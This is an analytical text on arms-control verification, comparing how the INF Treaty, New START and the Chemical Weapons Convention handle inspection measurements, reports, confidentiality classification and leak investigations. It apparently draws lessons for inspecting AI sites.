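Bases also contained crates and covered objects that might have hidden a missile. New START let the host reveal these a little at a time:

1. Inspectors measured the outside of the crate or cover. If it was too small to hold a treaty item, they had no right to look further.
2. If it was large enough, the escort partly uncovered the object, or let the inspectors view and measure it inside its container.
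3. If they still could not tell what it was, the escort fully uncovered it or took it out.

The treaty set the size limits in advance. At Russian bases for land-based missiles, the reference size was 19.5 metres long and 1.95 metres in diameter, and a container qualified for further inspection if each dimension was at least 97 percent of the reference. If a container was 18.9 metres long, just under the limit, inspectors could write down its length but could not ask what was inside.

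Submarine missiles stored in *loading tubes* also had a quota. On each inspection, the team leader could ask the host to remove the middle hatch from at most two tubes, and could have a missile taken out of its tube only once a year. Otherwise, inspectors relied on indirect measurements and reference material from the escort. A quota like this saves the host work, but the host still doesn't know which tube the inspectors will choose.

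### Managed access under the CWC

*Managed access* is the CWC's term for arrangements by which a host covers, removes or restricts sensitive things while still showing that it is complying. The rules are in Part X of the Verification Annex, which deals with challenge inspections. These can take place at sites that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as a military laboratory, so the host may have legitimate secrets of many kinds. It may:

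- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals listed in the treaty, or their breakdown products, are present.

The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of visiting all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

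The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or otherwise protected has no connection with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The INF Treaty had a similar rule for its short-notice visits to former missile bases. A host that had covered an object large enough to be a banned missile had to show that the object was not one, perhaps by partly uncovering or weighing it.

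The CWC sets a weaker standard of proof, though. The host must make a reasonable effort, which may not convince the inspectors, whereas the INF rule and New START's rule on non-nuclear objects required the host to satisfy them. The weaker standard makes sense for challenge inspections, because an accuser can choose a site for which the host has prepared no demonstration. But it also makes it easier for an uncooperative host to argue that it has done enough.

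Logging off computers would cause the most trouble at an AI site. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still look at the pipes and take samples when the computers are logged off, but inspectors checking a training run would lose most of their evidence. A treaty that copied this measure would also need to specify how the host must demonstrate compliance afterwards.

### Agreeing on a measurement

The host can easily dispute a measurement that appears only in one inspector's private notes. The INF Treaty addressed this with *certified measurements*, which an inspector and an escort both confirmed and signed for when they took them. The figures went into the inspection report. An escort who thought the tape had slipped had to object while the missile was still there to measure again.

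Inspectors took the measurements at active missile bases, but at former bases the host took every measurement at the inspectors' request. Former bases might by then have housed other weapons, and perhaps the host did not want foreign inspectors handling them. At the factory gates, inspectors measured missile canisters with their own equipment, and the escort observed and certified the results.

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* explains how inspectors were to measure an object's dimensions. The escort chose the points at which they measured. Length was the straight-line distance between the object's extreme points, and for a missile in a launch canister, inspectors ignored anything that stuck out. They could find a diameter by measuring across the object, around it, or between parallel vertical lines touching its sides. They had to measure each dimension at least twice and average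 the results. A result was acceptable if it was within three percent of the value the host had declared.

Suppose the host declares that a canister is 20.0 metres long. Three percent of that is 0.6 metres, so any average from 19.4 to 20.6 metres is acceptable. If the inspectors measure 20.3 and then 20.5 metres, the average is 20.4 metres, and the canister passes.

However, it is unclear whether the three percent tolerance applies to the average or to every reading. Under the annex, the average determines the dimension, but the tolerance applies to the result of "each measurement". If the two readings are 20.3 and 20.7 metres, the average of 20.5 is within the limit but the second reading is not. A drafter should specify which is meant.

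The three percent tolerance leaves room for a sagging tape and for rounding, since the two countries gave dimensions of two metres or more only to the nearest ten centimetres. But three percent of a 20-metre missile is 60 centimetres, so another type whose length differed by less than that could pass as the same type. Inspectors would then have to tell them apart by diameter or some other feature.

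The satellite receivers had a looser tolerance. A reading could differ from a silo's declared coordinates by up to 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. It counted as a match even if it also fitted a neighbouring silo. If neither of the two receivers gave a match, the inspectors recorded that in the report and carried on. The annex required the same if someone had broken a seal on a receiver's case or if no neutron detector worked. A faulty instrument therefore could not stop an inspection, although a host with something to hide might have wanted it to continue without a detector.

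### The neutron test

The neutron test for non-nuclear objects shows how two sides can agree on a calculation as well as a reading. The escort first took two readings of the natural background, at least 50 metres from the missile, and averaged them. If that average is *b*, the inspectors calculated a comparison number:

comparison number = *b* + 4√*b*, rounded up

The escort then took two readings at a point on the object that the inspectors had selected. If their average was no higher than the comparison number, the object was officially non-nuclear. With a background of 225 counts, for instance, the square root is 15 and the comparison number is 285, so an object averaging 262 would be officially non-nuclear.

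The formula allows for random variation in neutron counts, which typically vary between readings by about the square root of the expected count. The difference between two averages, each of two readings, varies by the same amount when both measure only the background. An object therefore failed only if it exceeded the background by more than four standard deviations, and roughly one harmless object in 30,000 would do so by chance. If the object stayed on the missile during the test, with warheads nearby, the inspectors used a different multiplier that the two governments had agreed on in the treaty's commission.

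The detectors counted neutrons without measuring their energies, so the figures in the report revealed little about how a weapon worked. A high count did not prove that the object was a warhead. The annex only required the inspectors to record that the count was above the comparison number, and the two governments were left to argue about what it meant. An electronic counter could do the arithmetic, but the host could ask for someone to check it by hand. This is a sensible protection against faulty software, but it only works for calculations this simple.

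Part II of the CWC's Verification Annex has no rule for signing individual measurements, but it protects the evidence by letting the host keep part of a chemical sample or take a duplicate. The host's representatives normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. Analysis happens on site where possible. If a sample goes elsewhere, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse it. A host that disputes the result can test its own portion, which is more convincing than objecting to the method.

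### Reading and copying the host's documents

New START inspectors mostly worked from documents that the host had prepared for them. The host drew site diagrams to scale and marked the boundaries and the buildings intended for treaty items. If it had since built or demolished such a building, the escort gave the team leader an updated diagram. Inspectors could also copy down the unique identifier on a missile or bomber. The host chose the size of the lettering, but inspectors had to be able to read it from where the escort had them stand. The host did not have to show its maintenance files to prove a missile's identity.

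CWC inspectors may examine records that the host made for its own use, such as batch records or purchase ledgers, and they decide which ones are relevant. Their right to ask questions is narrower, because the host can object that a question is irrelevant.

The treaty paragraph that gives inspectors this right does not mention copying, but a later paragraph implies that it happens. That paragraph requires the team to give the host, at the end of the inspection, a list of any samples, copies of written information and data, and other material it will take off the site. The team leader signs the document that includes this list, and the host's representative countersigns to show that he has taken notice of it. His signature does not mean that the host consents to each copy.

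Part II leaves several practical questions open, such as who operates the photocopier and whether the host may black out part of a page. The OPCW's inspection manual could answer some of these, as could a *facility agreement*, which a member state and the OPCW conclude for a particular site. Part II provides for both. A drafter could leave the details to documents like these, but the treaty itself should at least establish whether inspectors may take copies.

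CWC inspectors may not operate any part of a facility. If they want to see a valve opened or a process run, they ask the facility's representative, who must have it done as far as possible. If the same rule applied to computer records, an employee would open the files and run the searches while the inspectors watched the screen. That would make it harder for an inspector to copy files unnoticed, but the inspectors would need a way to tell whether the employee had shown them every matching record.

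The host also has the right to receive, on request, copies of the information and data that the Secretariat has gathered about its facility. It can then see what the team has taken and prepare an answer to any accusation based on that material.

Read literally, this right might cover the inspectors' notebooks, since they contain information about the facility. But the same part of the treaty makes the team's papers and records inviolable. The most reasonable reading is probably that the host can get copied documents, instrument readings and test results, while the inspectors' working notes remain private. The list of material leaving the site raises the same problem, since a notebook full of figures could count as "other material". New rules could avoid both disputes by defining working notes and stating whether the host has a right to copies of them.

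## Writing and signing the inspection report

Under Section XI of the Inspection Protocol, in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), an inspection team had two hours from the end of its inspection to give the escort a written report in English and Russian. All work after the inspection had to be finished within four hours, so a team that used its full two hours left the escort two hours to read the report, add comments and sign. At least two inspectors on each team had to speak the host's language, and they presumably did much of the writing.

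New START teams also handed over their reports during post-inspection procedures. Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) teams write both preliminary findings and a final report. Most of the rules for both are in Part II of the convention's Verification Annex, titled *General Rules of Verification*.

| | INF | New START | CWC preliminary findings | CWC final report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes | Team leader | Team leader | Inspection team | Inspectors; the Secretariat compiles laboratory results |
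| Deadline | Two hours after the inspection | During post-inspection procedures | 24 hours after the inspection | 10 days; 30 days to reach the Director-General with comments |
| Languages | English and Russian | English and Russian | None set in Part II | None set in Part II |
| Must contain | Type of inspection, site, treaty items observed, measurements | The same, plus items declared | Findings in a standard format | Facts relevant to compliance, the host's cooperation, unresolved questions |
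| Must leave out | Anything not factual | Anything not factual, apart from comments | No separate rule in Part II | Facts not relevant to compliance |
| Attachments | Photographs, site diagram | Photographs, site diagrams, the host's written briefing | List of samples, copies and other material leaving the site | Photographs of unresolved questions, inspectors' differing observations |
| Host's response | Written comments | Clarifications | Discussion at a meeting | Written comments in an annex |
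| Signatures | Team leader and escort | Team leader and escort | Team leader; host countersigns | None required by Part II |
| Copies | One each | One original each | Host receives the document | Host and Director-General |

### What each report contained

The INF report listed the numbers of missiles, missile stages, launchers and support equipment that the inspectors had seen, along with any certified measurements. The team leader attached the site diagram that the escort had supplied on arrival. An analyst in Washington or Moscow could then compare the count with the locations the host had given for the items.

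According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the New START report also included the numbers that the host had declared in its briefing. The host had to declare them in writing, and that document became part of the report, so a host caught with an extra missile couldn't later claim that the escort had mentioned it at the briefing. The INF Protocol did not require the escort to put the numbers in writing.

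If New START inspectors found a missile in a launcher that the host had declared empty, they could count its warheads and record the result in the report. The report also had to give the time the warhead inspection ended. The team leader and the escort had to agree on this time, because any remaining inspection work at the base had to finish within 24 hours of it.

The two governments later added more entries. A set of texts that begins with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) includes an agreement from September 2012 on seals for the containers that held radiation detectors. If the inspectors' equipment showed that someone had tampered with a container, the team leader gave the escort the data before leaving the country, and a copy went into the report.

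Another agreement, from February 2014, concerned the cover that the United States placed over the warheads of its Trident II submarine missile. Russian inspectors had probably worried that if a cover was fitted differently from the one they had seen at a demonstration in 2005, it could conceal something. Under the agreement, the Americans measured twice from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor, and the inspectors read the results and averaged them. The average had to be within three centimetres of 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. The team then recorded the results in the report, which showed where the cover sat without revealing the shape beneath it.

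INF monitors at the factory gates reported within three days of the end of each month. Their report listed the number of departing vehicles that the host had declared to be carrying a missile or stage at least as large and heavy as a banned one. It also included any measurements of the canisters and, if the monitors had looked inside one, the length and diameter of the missile's stages. It did not have to list other traffic, so a month's report from the gate at Votkinsk could contain only one number and a few dimensions.

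CWC teams write their preliminary findings in a standard format. The UK government's (2016) guide for industrial sites includes an eleven-page template, so plant managers can see what the team will have to fill in. The final report must include the relevant results of any laboratory analysis, with details of the equipment and methods. If inspectors disagree, they may attach their differing observations, a right that Section XI did not give to dissenting INF inspectors.

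The INF negotiators also made a cross-referencing mistake that is easy to repeat. Section XI of the signed text required the report to include measurements recorded under a particular paragraph, but that paragraph only let the escort observe the inspectors' equipment. The rule on measurements was in the next paragraph. The two governments corrected the paragraph number in an exchange of notes on 21 May 1988, eleven days before the treaty entered into force.

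### The CWC timetable

Suppose a CWC inspection of a chemical plant ends on 1 June. The team then has 24 hours to meet the host's representatives and the staff responsible for the plant and go over its preliminary findings. The inspectors complete the final report by 11 June and send it to the host immediately. The report and any comments from the host must reach the Director-General by 1 July.

Part II refers to comments that the host may "immediately make", although the deadlines leave up to 20 days for them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles the government's side of the process, uses part of that time to consult the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-inspection activities*, the bureau forwards the report to the plant and allows it at least seven working days to comment. That is usually nine to eleven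 calendar days, so if the report arrived on 11 June, the bureau would then have about ten days left. It considers the company's comments as far as possible, but the government decides what to send to the OPCW.

In India, the plant's staff also review the preliminary findings, together with officials from the National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW for India. Both groups receive a copy.

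Ten days is a tight limit if a sample has to go to outside laboratories, because their results belong in the final report. Part II requires the Secretariat to have the analysis done quickly but sets no separate deadline for results that arrive late.

A challenge inspection may last up to 84 hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, unless the team and the host agree to extend it. The bureau's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) puts the deadline for preliminary findings at between 111 and 192 hours after the team lands, depending on the circumstances.

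Part X of the Verification Annex then requires the team to send a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to its normal place of work. The Director-General passes it to the host, the accusing state and the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states. The host must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30.

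The host has more influence over this draft than over an ordinary report. It can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants to keep inside the Secretariat, and propose changes to the text. The Secretariat decides whether to adopt those changes, and does so where possible. After an ordinary inspection, the host can only add comments to a report the inspectors have already finished.

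### An ambiguity from question to referral

Suppose a treaty requires the host to cut at least 80 centimetres off the frame of a missile launcher, so that nobody can use the launcher again. INF inspectors measure the severed piece and find it is 74 centimetres long. When the team leader asks the escort for an explanation, the escort says that the end broke off during cutting and that a worker threw it away.

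If the inspectors were not convinced by the escort's answer and asked for a photograph, the escort might refuse on the grounds that no ambiguity remained. The two governments ruled this out in an agreed minute of 12 May 1988, which had the same force as the treaty. It required the host to take the photograph if the inspecting side believed that the ambiguity remained, even if the escort disagreed.

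The team leader then writes the question, the escort's explanation and the certified measurement into the report and attaches the photograph. If someone finds the broken end in a scrap bin before the team leaves, the report should record that too, because the two sides had to resolve factual ambiguities when possible. Otherwise the question is still unresolved when the team leaves.

Under the INF Treaty, the inspectors' government then decided whether to take the matter to the Special Verification Commission. Officials might conclude that six centimetres of scrap metal was too little to dispute, or wait to see whether the next launcher had the same problem.

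The Bilateral Consultative Commission worked in much the same way for New START. It had to meet if either side asked, and at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise. Either government could put a compliance question on the agenda. The proceedings were confidential, which probably made it easier for a host to admit a mistake. But the commission consisted of the two governments, so it could not settle a question unless both agreed.

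The CWC gives individual governments less discretion. If its inspectors had the same doubt about a piece of destroyed production equipment, they would have to include the question in the final report. The Director-General must then ask the host for clarification. If the uncertainty remains, or if the facts suggest that the host has broken its obligations, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay.

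This procedure helps small states because the question can reach the Executive Council without any of them having to accuse a powerful state. It still depends on the Director-General to judge whether the host's answer has removed the uncertainty. After a challenge inspection, the council always reviews the final report, and it can also consider whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so.

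### What a signature concedes

If the escort signs the report on the launcher, the host has almost certainly not admitted that it cut the frame in the wrong place. Section XI does not define the effect of a signature, but the report may contain both the inspectors' question and the host's reply, and nobody could sincerely agree with both. The signatures more likely confirm that this is the report the team delivered, with these photographs and comments. The team leader can likewise sign without accepting the explanation of the broken end.

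The host would find it harder to dispute the 74 centimetres, which is a certified measurement.

Under the CWC, the host countersigns the preliminary findings only to acknowledge them, and Part II does not require the host to sign the final report.

It is less clear what a team leader concedes by signing a report that mentions no ambiguities. New START did not limit the commission's agenda to questions that inspectors had written down, so a government could raise a problem that its team had missed. But the host would point to the signed report, and might already have scrapped the launcher in question. So a team leader with even a small doubt had good reason to record it on site.

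Neither Section XI nor Part II covers a host's refusal to sign. Both require the signature, but an escort could still withhold it and later argue that the report was incomplete. New rules could let the team leader record the refusal and any reason for it, and could specify that the report remains valid.

### What a facts-only report leaves out

INF and New START reports had to be factual. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the facts to be relevant to compliance. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* repeats this rule and requires the Secretariat, if necessary, to put the information into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone other than the host. For example, the Secretariat might replace a reactor's exact capacity with a statement that the capacity matched the declaration. The OPCW also classifies the finished report.

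The relevance rule protects a plant's trade secrets and a base's security arrangements, which inspectors may see but have no reason to report. But inspectors have only days to judge what is relevant. A team may leave an unusual pump out of its report because it seems unimportant, and another team may later find the same pump at a second plant.

A purely factual report also omits the inspectors' conclusions. It can say that a piece measured 74 centimetres, but not that the host wanted to keep the launcher usable. Omitting conclusions is sensible because a team that has spent a day at one base knows less than a government with satellite pictures and reports from other inspections. It also makes the report easier for an escort to sign.

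Under the INF Treaty, Section XI expressly gave only the host the right to add comments to the report, so an inspection team had to present a suspicion as an ambiguity or save it for the debriefing at home. New START relaxed the rule by letting the inspecting side add comments.

Section XI did not stop inspectors from speaking freely at that debriefing. The INF Protocol prohibited them from disclosing what they had learned without the inspecting side's permission, but the inspecting side was their own government. Section XI therefore limited the shared document much more than what Washington or Moscow could find out. The OPCW's member states have no right to question its inspectors privately about a visit, so they may have no other way to learn a fact that is missing from a CWC report.

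The INF list of required report contents did not include a host's refusal to cooperate. The monthly report from Votkinsk for March 1990 had to give the number of missile railcars and any measurements, but it did not have to mention that the Soviets had refused to let the Americans scan the railcars. The CWC report has a part on the host's cooperation where inspectors can record such refusals, and New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed statements about the escort's conduct.

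The INF list did not require inspectors to name the places they had not entered. Inspectors might report "no missiles observed" after searching every building or only half of them, and a reader in the capital might not be able to tell which. A drafter could fix this by requiring the report to list everything inspectors asked to see but were not shown, and everything they had a right to see but did not have time to check.

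## Classifying, storing and releasing the information afterwards

Under the INF Inspection Protocol, an American inspector who had measured missiles in the Soviet Union needed the US government's permission to talk about it, but not the Soviet government's. In the Federation of American Scientists copy of the protocol, the secrecy clause had no time limit and still bound inspectors after their assignment ended. The clause bound only the inspectors, so it would not have stopped the US government from publishing a measurement from a Soviet base.

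Under New START, inspectors again needed their own government's consent to disclose anything publicly, but that government could consent only if the host government also agreed, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A retired American inspector who wanted to describe a Russian missile base in his memoirs therefore needed permission from both governments.

### What the two governments could publish

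New START also restricted the governments themselves:

- Each could publish data about its own strategic weapons.
- Each could publish the overall totals that the treaty limited, such as the number of deployed warheads.
- They had to agree in the Bilateral Consultative Commission before publishing anything else they had obtained through the treaty.
- Site diagrams, geographic coordinates and the unique identifiers on missiles and bombers stayed secret unless the commission agreed otherwise.

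Under these rules, the public could learn how many warheads a country had deployed, but a host country could veto the publication of evidence against itself, such as inspectors' finding that a particular missile carried one warhead too many.

The other government could still make an accusation. On 31 January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of New START, according to *The New START Agreement* (2017), a fact sheet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has since updated. Washington complained that Russia had refused to admit inspectors and avoided talks about it. American officials could explain this without releasing anything an inspector had seen. A complaint about a warhead count would have been harder to make in public, because the accuser could not have shown the inspection report.

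According to the American commentary, an inspector's duty of secrecy continues after their career ends, but the commentary does not address whether it continues after the treaty ends. Now that New START has expired, a government could argue that the host's veto expired with it. National secrecy laws probably still bind the inspectors, but a government can change those laws or make exceptions. If negotiators want the host's veto to continue after the treaty ends, new rules should state this.

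### Why the CWC needs a classification system

The missile treaties' inspection rules did not include classification levels. Each government presumably stored its inspection reports with its other secrets and protected them under its own law. Each also held the other's secrets, so a government that leaked had to expect the other to leak in return.

The OPCW has no missile bases or chemical plants of its own to protect, so members cannot rely on that kind of restraint. Its Secretariat has a multinational staff and holds information about military sites and private companies in many countries. Companies may worry that an inspector will later work for a competitor, and governments that a rival's citizen will read their files.

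Two main documents contain the rules that address these worries. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, is part of the treaty and sets out the principles. The Policy on Confidentiality, which member states adopted in 1997, contains the detail. The version issued by the OPCW (2017) includes later amendments.

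The Policy leaves many practical matters, such as locks and methods of destroying files, to directives from the Director-General. Member states must approve changes to the Policy at their conference, but the Director-General can update a directive without their approval. Drafters could likewise leave anything that depends on technology to directives.

### What counts as confidential

The Policy defines *information* broadly to include documents, photographs, computer data and observations, even if they are wrong. It also includes chemical samples, because further analysis can reveal more than the inspectors set out to learn. Even an inspector's clothes can carry information if they pick up dust from a plant.

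Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. It also becomes confidential if the Director-General decides that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the way the convention works.

The Director-General has to weigh four factors: the damage that disclosure could cause, the advantage it could give to whoever received the information, the needs of verification, and the benefits of informing people about the convention's work. The first two also guide the choice of classification level.

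A leak that damages one party usually gives another an advantage. If a company's recipe for a catalyst leaks, the company loses money and its competitor gains. But a leaked inspection schedule might do no harm to the plants on it, while giving time to prepare to a plant that is hiding something. That would damage the convention itself, which also counts as damage under the Policy.

A state that designates its own information as confidential does not have to pass the same test, though the Policy suggests that it could consider the same factors. The state may not use the designation to hide a violation or to withhold information that the convention entitles other members to receive. This rule is generous to hosts but probably necessary, since a company would be reluctant to open its records if an official in The Hague could decide that they were not confidential.

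### The three levels

The OPCW has three classification levels. They apply to confidential information, whether the Secretariat produced it or received it from a state.

| | OPCW Restricted | OPCW Protected | OPCW Highly Protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Would be prejudicial | May cause substantial damage | Would cause serious damage |
| Typical examples | General reports on verification results; routine confidential letters | Inspection reports; facility agreements; inspection plans | Samples and test results; site photographs; customer lists |
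| Staff access | Need to know | Need to know, with reference to the person's specific duties | The same, with written authorisation for each case |
| Copying | As few copies as possible, under conditions that auditors can check | The same | The same, plus a second person's consent or a standing order, and a number on each copy |

At every classification level, disclosure could harm the convention, a state, a company or an individual citizen. A general report on the year's inspections might be Restricted because its early release could embarrass a member. An agreement on how to inspect a particular factory might be Protected because it describes the layout. A list of the factory's customers and the amount each bought would normally be Highly Protected.

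The three tests are worded inconsistently. Information qualifies as Protected if disclosure *may* cause substantial damage, but as Highly Protected only if disclosure *would* cause serious damage, so it is unclear how to classify a document whose disclosure might cause serious damage but probably wouldn't. Under the Policy, inspectors who are in doubt must use the strictest applicable protection, which partly solves the problem for inspections. A drafter could avoid it by using the same verb in all three tests.

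The examples are also only a guide. A state's declaration of its chemical stocks appears under all three classification levels, and the state that submits it chooses which one applies.

A classification level determines how carefully people must handle a document, but does not by itself determine who may receive it. If the convention entitles all members to a declaration, they all receive it, even if it is classified Highly Protected, the highest level. Without this rule, a state could keep its declaration from the other members by classifying it at that level. Even an unclassified document becomes public only if the OPCW separately approves its release.

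### Who sets and changes a level

A state sets the classification level for information it provides. If it hands over something that looks confidential without specifying a level, the Director-General assigns a provisional one and promptly consults the state. When Secretariat staff write a document, the author proposes a level and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. The author must normally choose a level at least as high as that of the most sensitive source.

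The host can set an initial classification level during an inspection, and it takes effect immediately. If the host reveals something sensitive without specifying a level, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected, so a document is still protected if an escort forgets to classify it.

Lowering a classification level is harder, because the Secretariat needs a state's written consent before it can reclassify or declassify information from that state, even if the information appears in one of the Secretariat's own reports. The Secretariat must make any classification change a state requests for its own information. Other states that have received the information, and senior Secretariat staff who use it, can also request a change if they have a clear operational need.

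The Confidentiality Annex called for clear criteria on how long information should stay confidential. Under the Policy, the state providing the information may set a period, and if it doesn't, the classification has no time limit. The Director-General can ask the state from time to time to agree to declassification, but a government has little reason to spend time reviewing old factory data. If classification instead expired by default after, say, 20 years unless the host renewed it, the work would fall to the state that wants the information kept secret.

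### Reading, copying and sending files

Access depends on *need to know*, meaning that a person must need the information for a particular task. Seniority alone does not entitle anyone to read a file. Each Secretariat post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may need. The state concerned must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to information about that state. For inspectors, the notice proposing their appointment meets this requirement.

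Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years. The Confidentiality Annex separately prohibits them from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised people after they leave, and sets no end date, so this duty continues after the agreement expires. The secrecy agreement may give the Secretariat an additional legal basis for action against a former employee.

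The Secretariat must record who has seen each confidential item and when. Where possible, it stores information about a plant under a code instead of the plant's name, so someone who steals one file may not know which plant it describes. When staff destroy files, they must record the destruction and follow procedures for having witnesses present.

Some plans and photographs never need to go to The Hague, because inspectors can leave them locked up at the plant and consult them on the next visit. The Secretariat then does not have to classify them, but inspectors must treat them as at least Highly Protected while using them. Anyone worried about leaks from an international body might prefer this arrangement. However, it gives the host custody of evidence that inspectors may later need to use against it, so the inspectors would want at least a seal on the cabinet.

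The Policy covers files sent by email and other electronic means as well as paper. The Director-General's procedures must ensure that:

- the file reaches the right destination;
- only authorised users can access the data;
- the recipient can check that the sender is authorised.

Staff should send confidential information by telecommunications only when there is a clear operational need. The list does not include a check that nobody has altered the file in transit, although the Director-General's directive could add one. A changed digit in a laboratory result could do as much harm as a leak, so drafters should expressly require this check.

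Governments that receive OPCW information must protect it at least as well as they protect their own information at a comparable level. If the Secretariat asks, they must explain how they handle it. An observer on a challenge inspection must follow the same secrecy rules, and the accusing state must make sure it can punish the observer for a leak.

### Classifying a sample inspection report

Suppose CWC inspectors visit a plant that makes a pesticide ingredient. They check the plant's output, look at its process records and take a sample. They also have a photograph taken of a valve whose purpose the escort cannot explain. The Secretariat might classify the report as follows.

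1. **Check the existing agreement.** If the plant has a facility agreement, it may already specify levels for some of the information. In this case, assume that it doesn't.
2. **Ask the host.** The escort designates the output figures as Protected, but forgets to mention the reactor's temperature and pressure. The inspectors therefore treat those figures as Highly Protected.
3. **Remove what is irrelevant.** A customer list is visible on a desk at the edge of the photograph. The inspectors may not keep or circulate it, even within the team. They ask the host to take the picture again and give the first print back, or destroy it under the host's supervision.
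4. **Settle what stays in.** The host objects to including the valve. The two sides consult, and the team still considers it relevant to compliance. The host then cannot keep it out of the preliminary findings.
5. **Leave documents behind where possible.** The inspectors used a diagram of the production process but do not need it in The Hague. It stays locked up at the plant.
6. **Mark each part.** The output figures are Protected. The process data, photograph and test results are Highly Protected, unless the host specifies something lower.
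7. **Mark the whole report.** The report takes the level of its most sensitive part, so the team marks it Highly Protected, even though the Policy gives inspection reports as an example of Protected information.
8. **Confirm the level.** The report goes to the Secretariat, where the receiving unit checks the markings. The Director-General or a delegate has the final say over the parts the Secretariat produced, but cannot lower the level of the host's own information without its written consent.
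9. **Prepare a shorter version if others need it.** This might state that output matched the declaration and that the sample contained no undeclared listed chemicals. With the host's consent, the Secretariat could classify it as Restricted.

The team can also put the sensitive parts in a separate annex, leaving the main text unclassified. The complete document must still carry the highest marking of any of its parts, but staff can share the main text without reviewing it line by line. This is much more convenient than restricting the whole report when only two pages of test results are secret.

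Without the fourth step, a host could use confidentiality to remove an awkward finding. Under the Policy, the host can decide how carefully others must treat the photograph of the valve, but it cannot make the inspectors conceal that they asked about it.

The Policy also makes it harder for inspectors to keep private notes. It presumes that any material not listed and copied for the host is irrelevant, so inspectors should return or destroy it. It also states that information the host considers confidential may leave the site only if the host consents or has received a copy. Read strictly, this would cover a page of reactor temperatures in an inspector's notebook. Yet the same paragraph requires respect for the immunities in the treaty's Verification Annex, which makes the team's papers inviolable. The Policy favours the host more than the Verification Annex does, but does not settle which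 rule prevails.

### Releasing information outside the OPCW

The Policy uses *release* only for disclosure outside the OPCW and its members' governments. Sending a classified report to a member's foreign ministry is *dissemination*, while giving it to a newspaper or a university is release.

The Director-General can publish general information about the convention's operation if it does not concern a particular state. To publish unclassified information about a state, he needs that state's request or consent. Confidential information can go to an outside body, such as the United Nations, on a restricted basis. If the state concerned does not request or consent to this, the Executive Council or the full conference of members must decide.

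But the Policy is not entirely clear whether those bodies can overrule a state that refuses consent to a release. The Director-General must obtain the state's written consent when preparing the release, and the state may not withhold it to avoid its obligations under the convention. A guilty state would presumably deny that this was its motive. The Executive Council could go ahead anyway, but the state could reasonably argue that the Council had ignored a required step. A drafter who wants an international body to report violations to the Security Council should say explicitly that the host state cannot prevent it.

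### Investigating a breach

Under the Policy, a *breach of confidentiality* includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, regardless of intent or harm. Staff can also violate their obligations without disclosing anything, for example by leaving a Highly Protected file in an unlocked room.

The Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication of a violation, or if a member state alleges a breach. The main steps are:

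1. **Preliminary review.** The Director-General decides whether there is enough evidence to justify continuing. If so, and a state's interests are involved, the Executive Council is told that an investigation is in progress.
2. **Temporary measures.** An employee under suspicion may lose access to information or face suspension, including suspension of pay.
3. **Inquiry.** Investigators interview staff, examine evidence and consult the states concerned. If they need more than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report.
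4. **Report.** The full version goes to those directly involved, including any accused employee. Other member states can request a version without the confidential details. If the investigation finds no breach, the report should clear the accused.
5. **Action.** The Director-General can discipline current staff. Former staff can receive a written reprimand, lose certain financial benefits or be barred from working for the OPCW again.

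OPCW staff normally have immunity from national courts for their official acts. The Director-General can lift this immunity for current or former staff only if the breach was serious, the investigation has established who was responsible, and someone has suffered damage. A national court can then hear the case if national law allows it. The convention does not create an international court for inspectors, so the outcome may depend on where the person lives.

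If a government appears to have leaked the information, it must help with the investigation and take appropriate legal action at home. The Director-General can also take the matter to the Executive Council.

Disputes between a member state and the OPCW over a breach go to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. States nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity. The Commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to this in advance.

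A company whose secrets leak may struggle to recover its losses. The Confidentiality Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by members of its Secretariat. The company might be able to sue the individual responsible if the Director-General lifts that person's immunity, but an inspector is unlikely to have enough money to pay for a lost trade secret. The Policy leaves compensation to national governments and does not require them to provide it.

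The exemption does not mention outside laboratories, although the Policy requires them to sign secrecy agreements, so it is less clear who would pay if one leaked a test result. AI companies would probably ask about this early in any negotiation. A compensation fund paid for by member states might reassure them, but the states would have to agree on how much a leaked secret was worth.

### The Douma disclosures

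The best-known dispute over these rules followed a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later, an internal engineering assessment appeared online. It argued that two gas cylinders found at the scene had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Supporters of the Syrian government cited it as evidence that someone had staged the attack.

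The OPCW published the results of its investigation into the disclosures in February 2020. It found that two former inspectors, whom it called Inspectors A and B, had breached their confidentiality obligations. According to the OPCW, Inspector A had played only a minor supporting role and had written the assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. Inspector B had left before most of the analysis was done. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, denied that they were whistle-blowers and said they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

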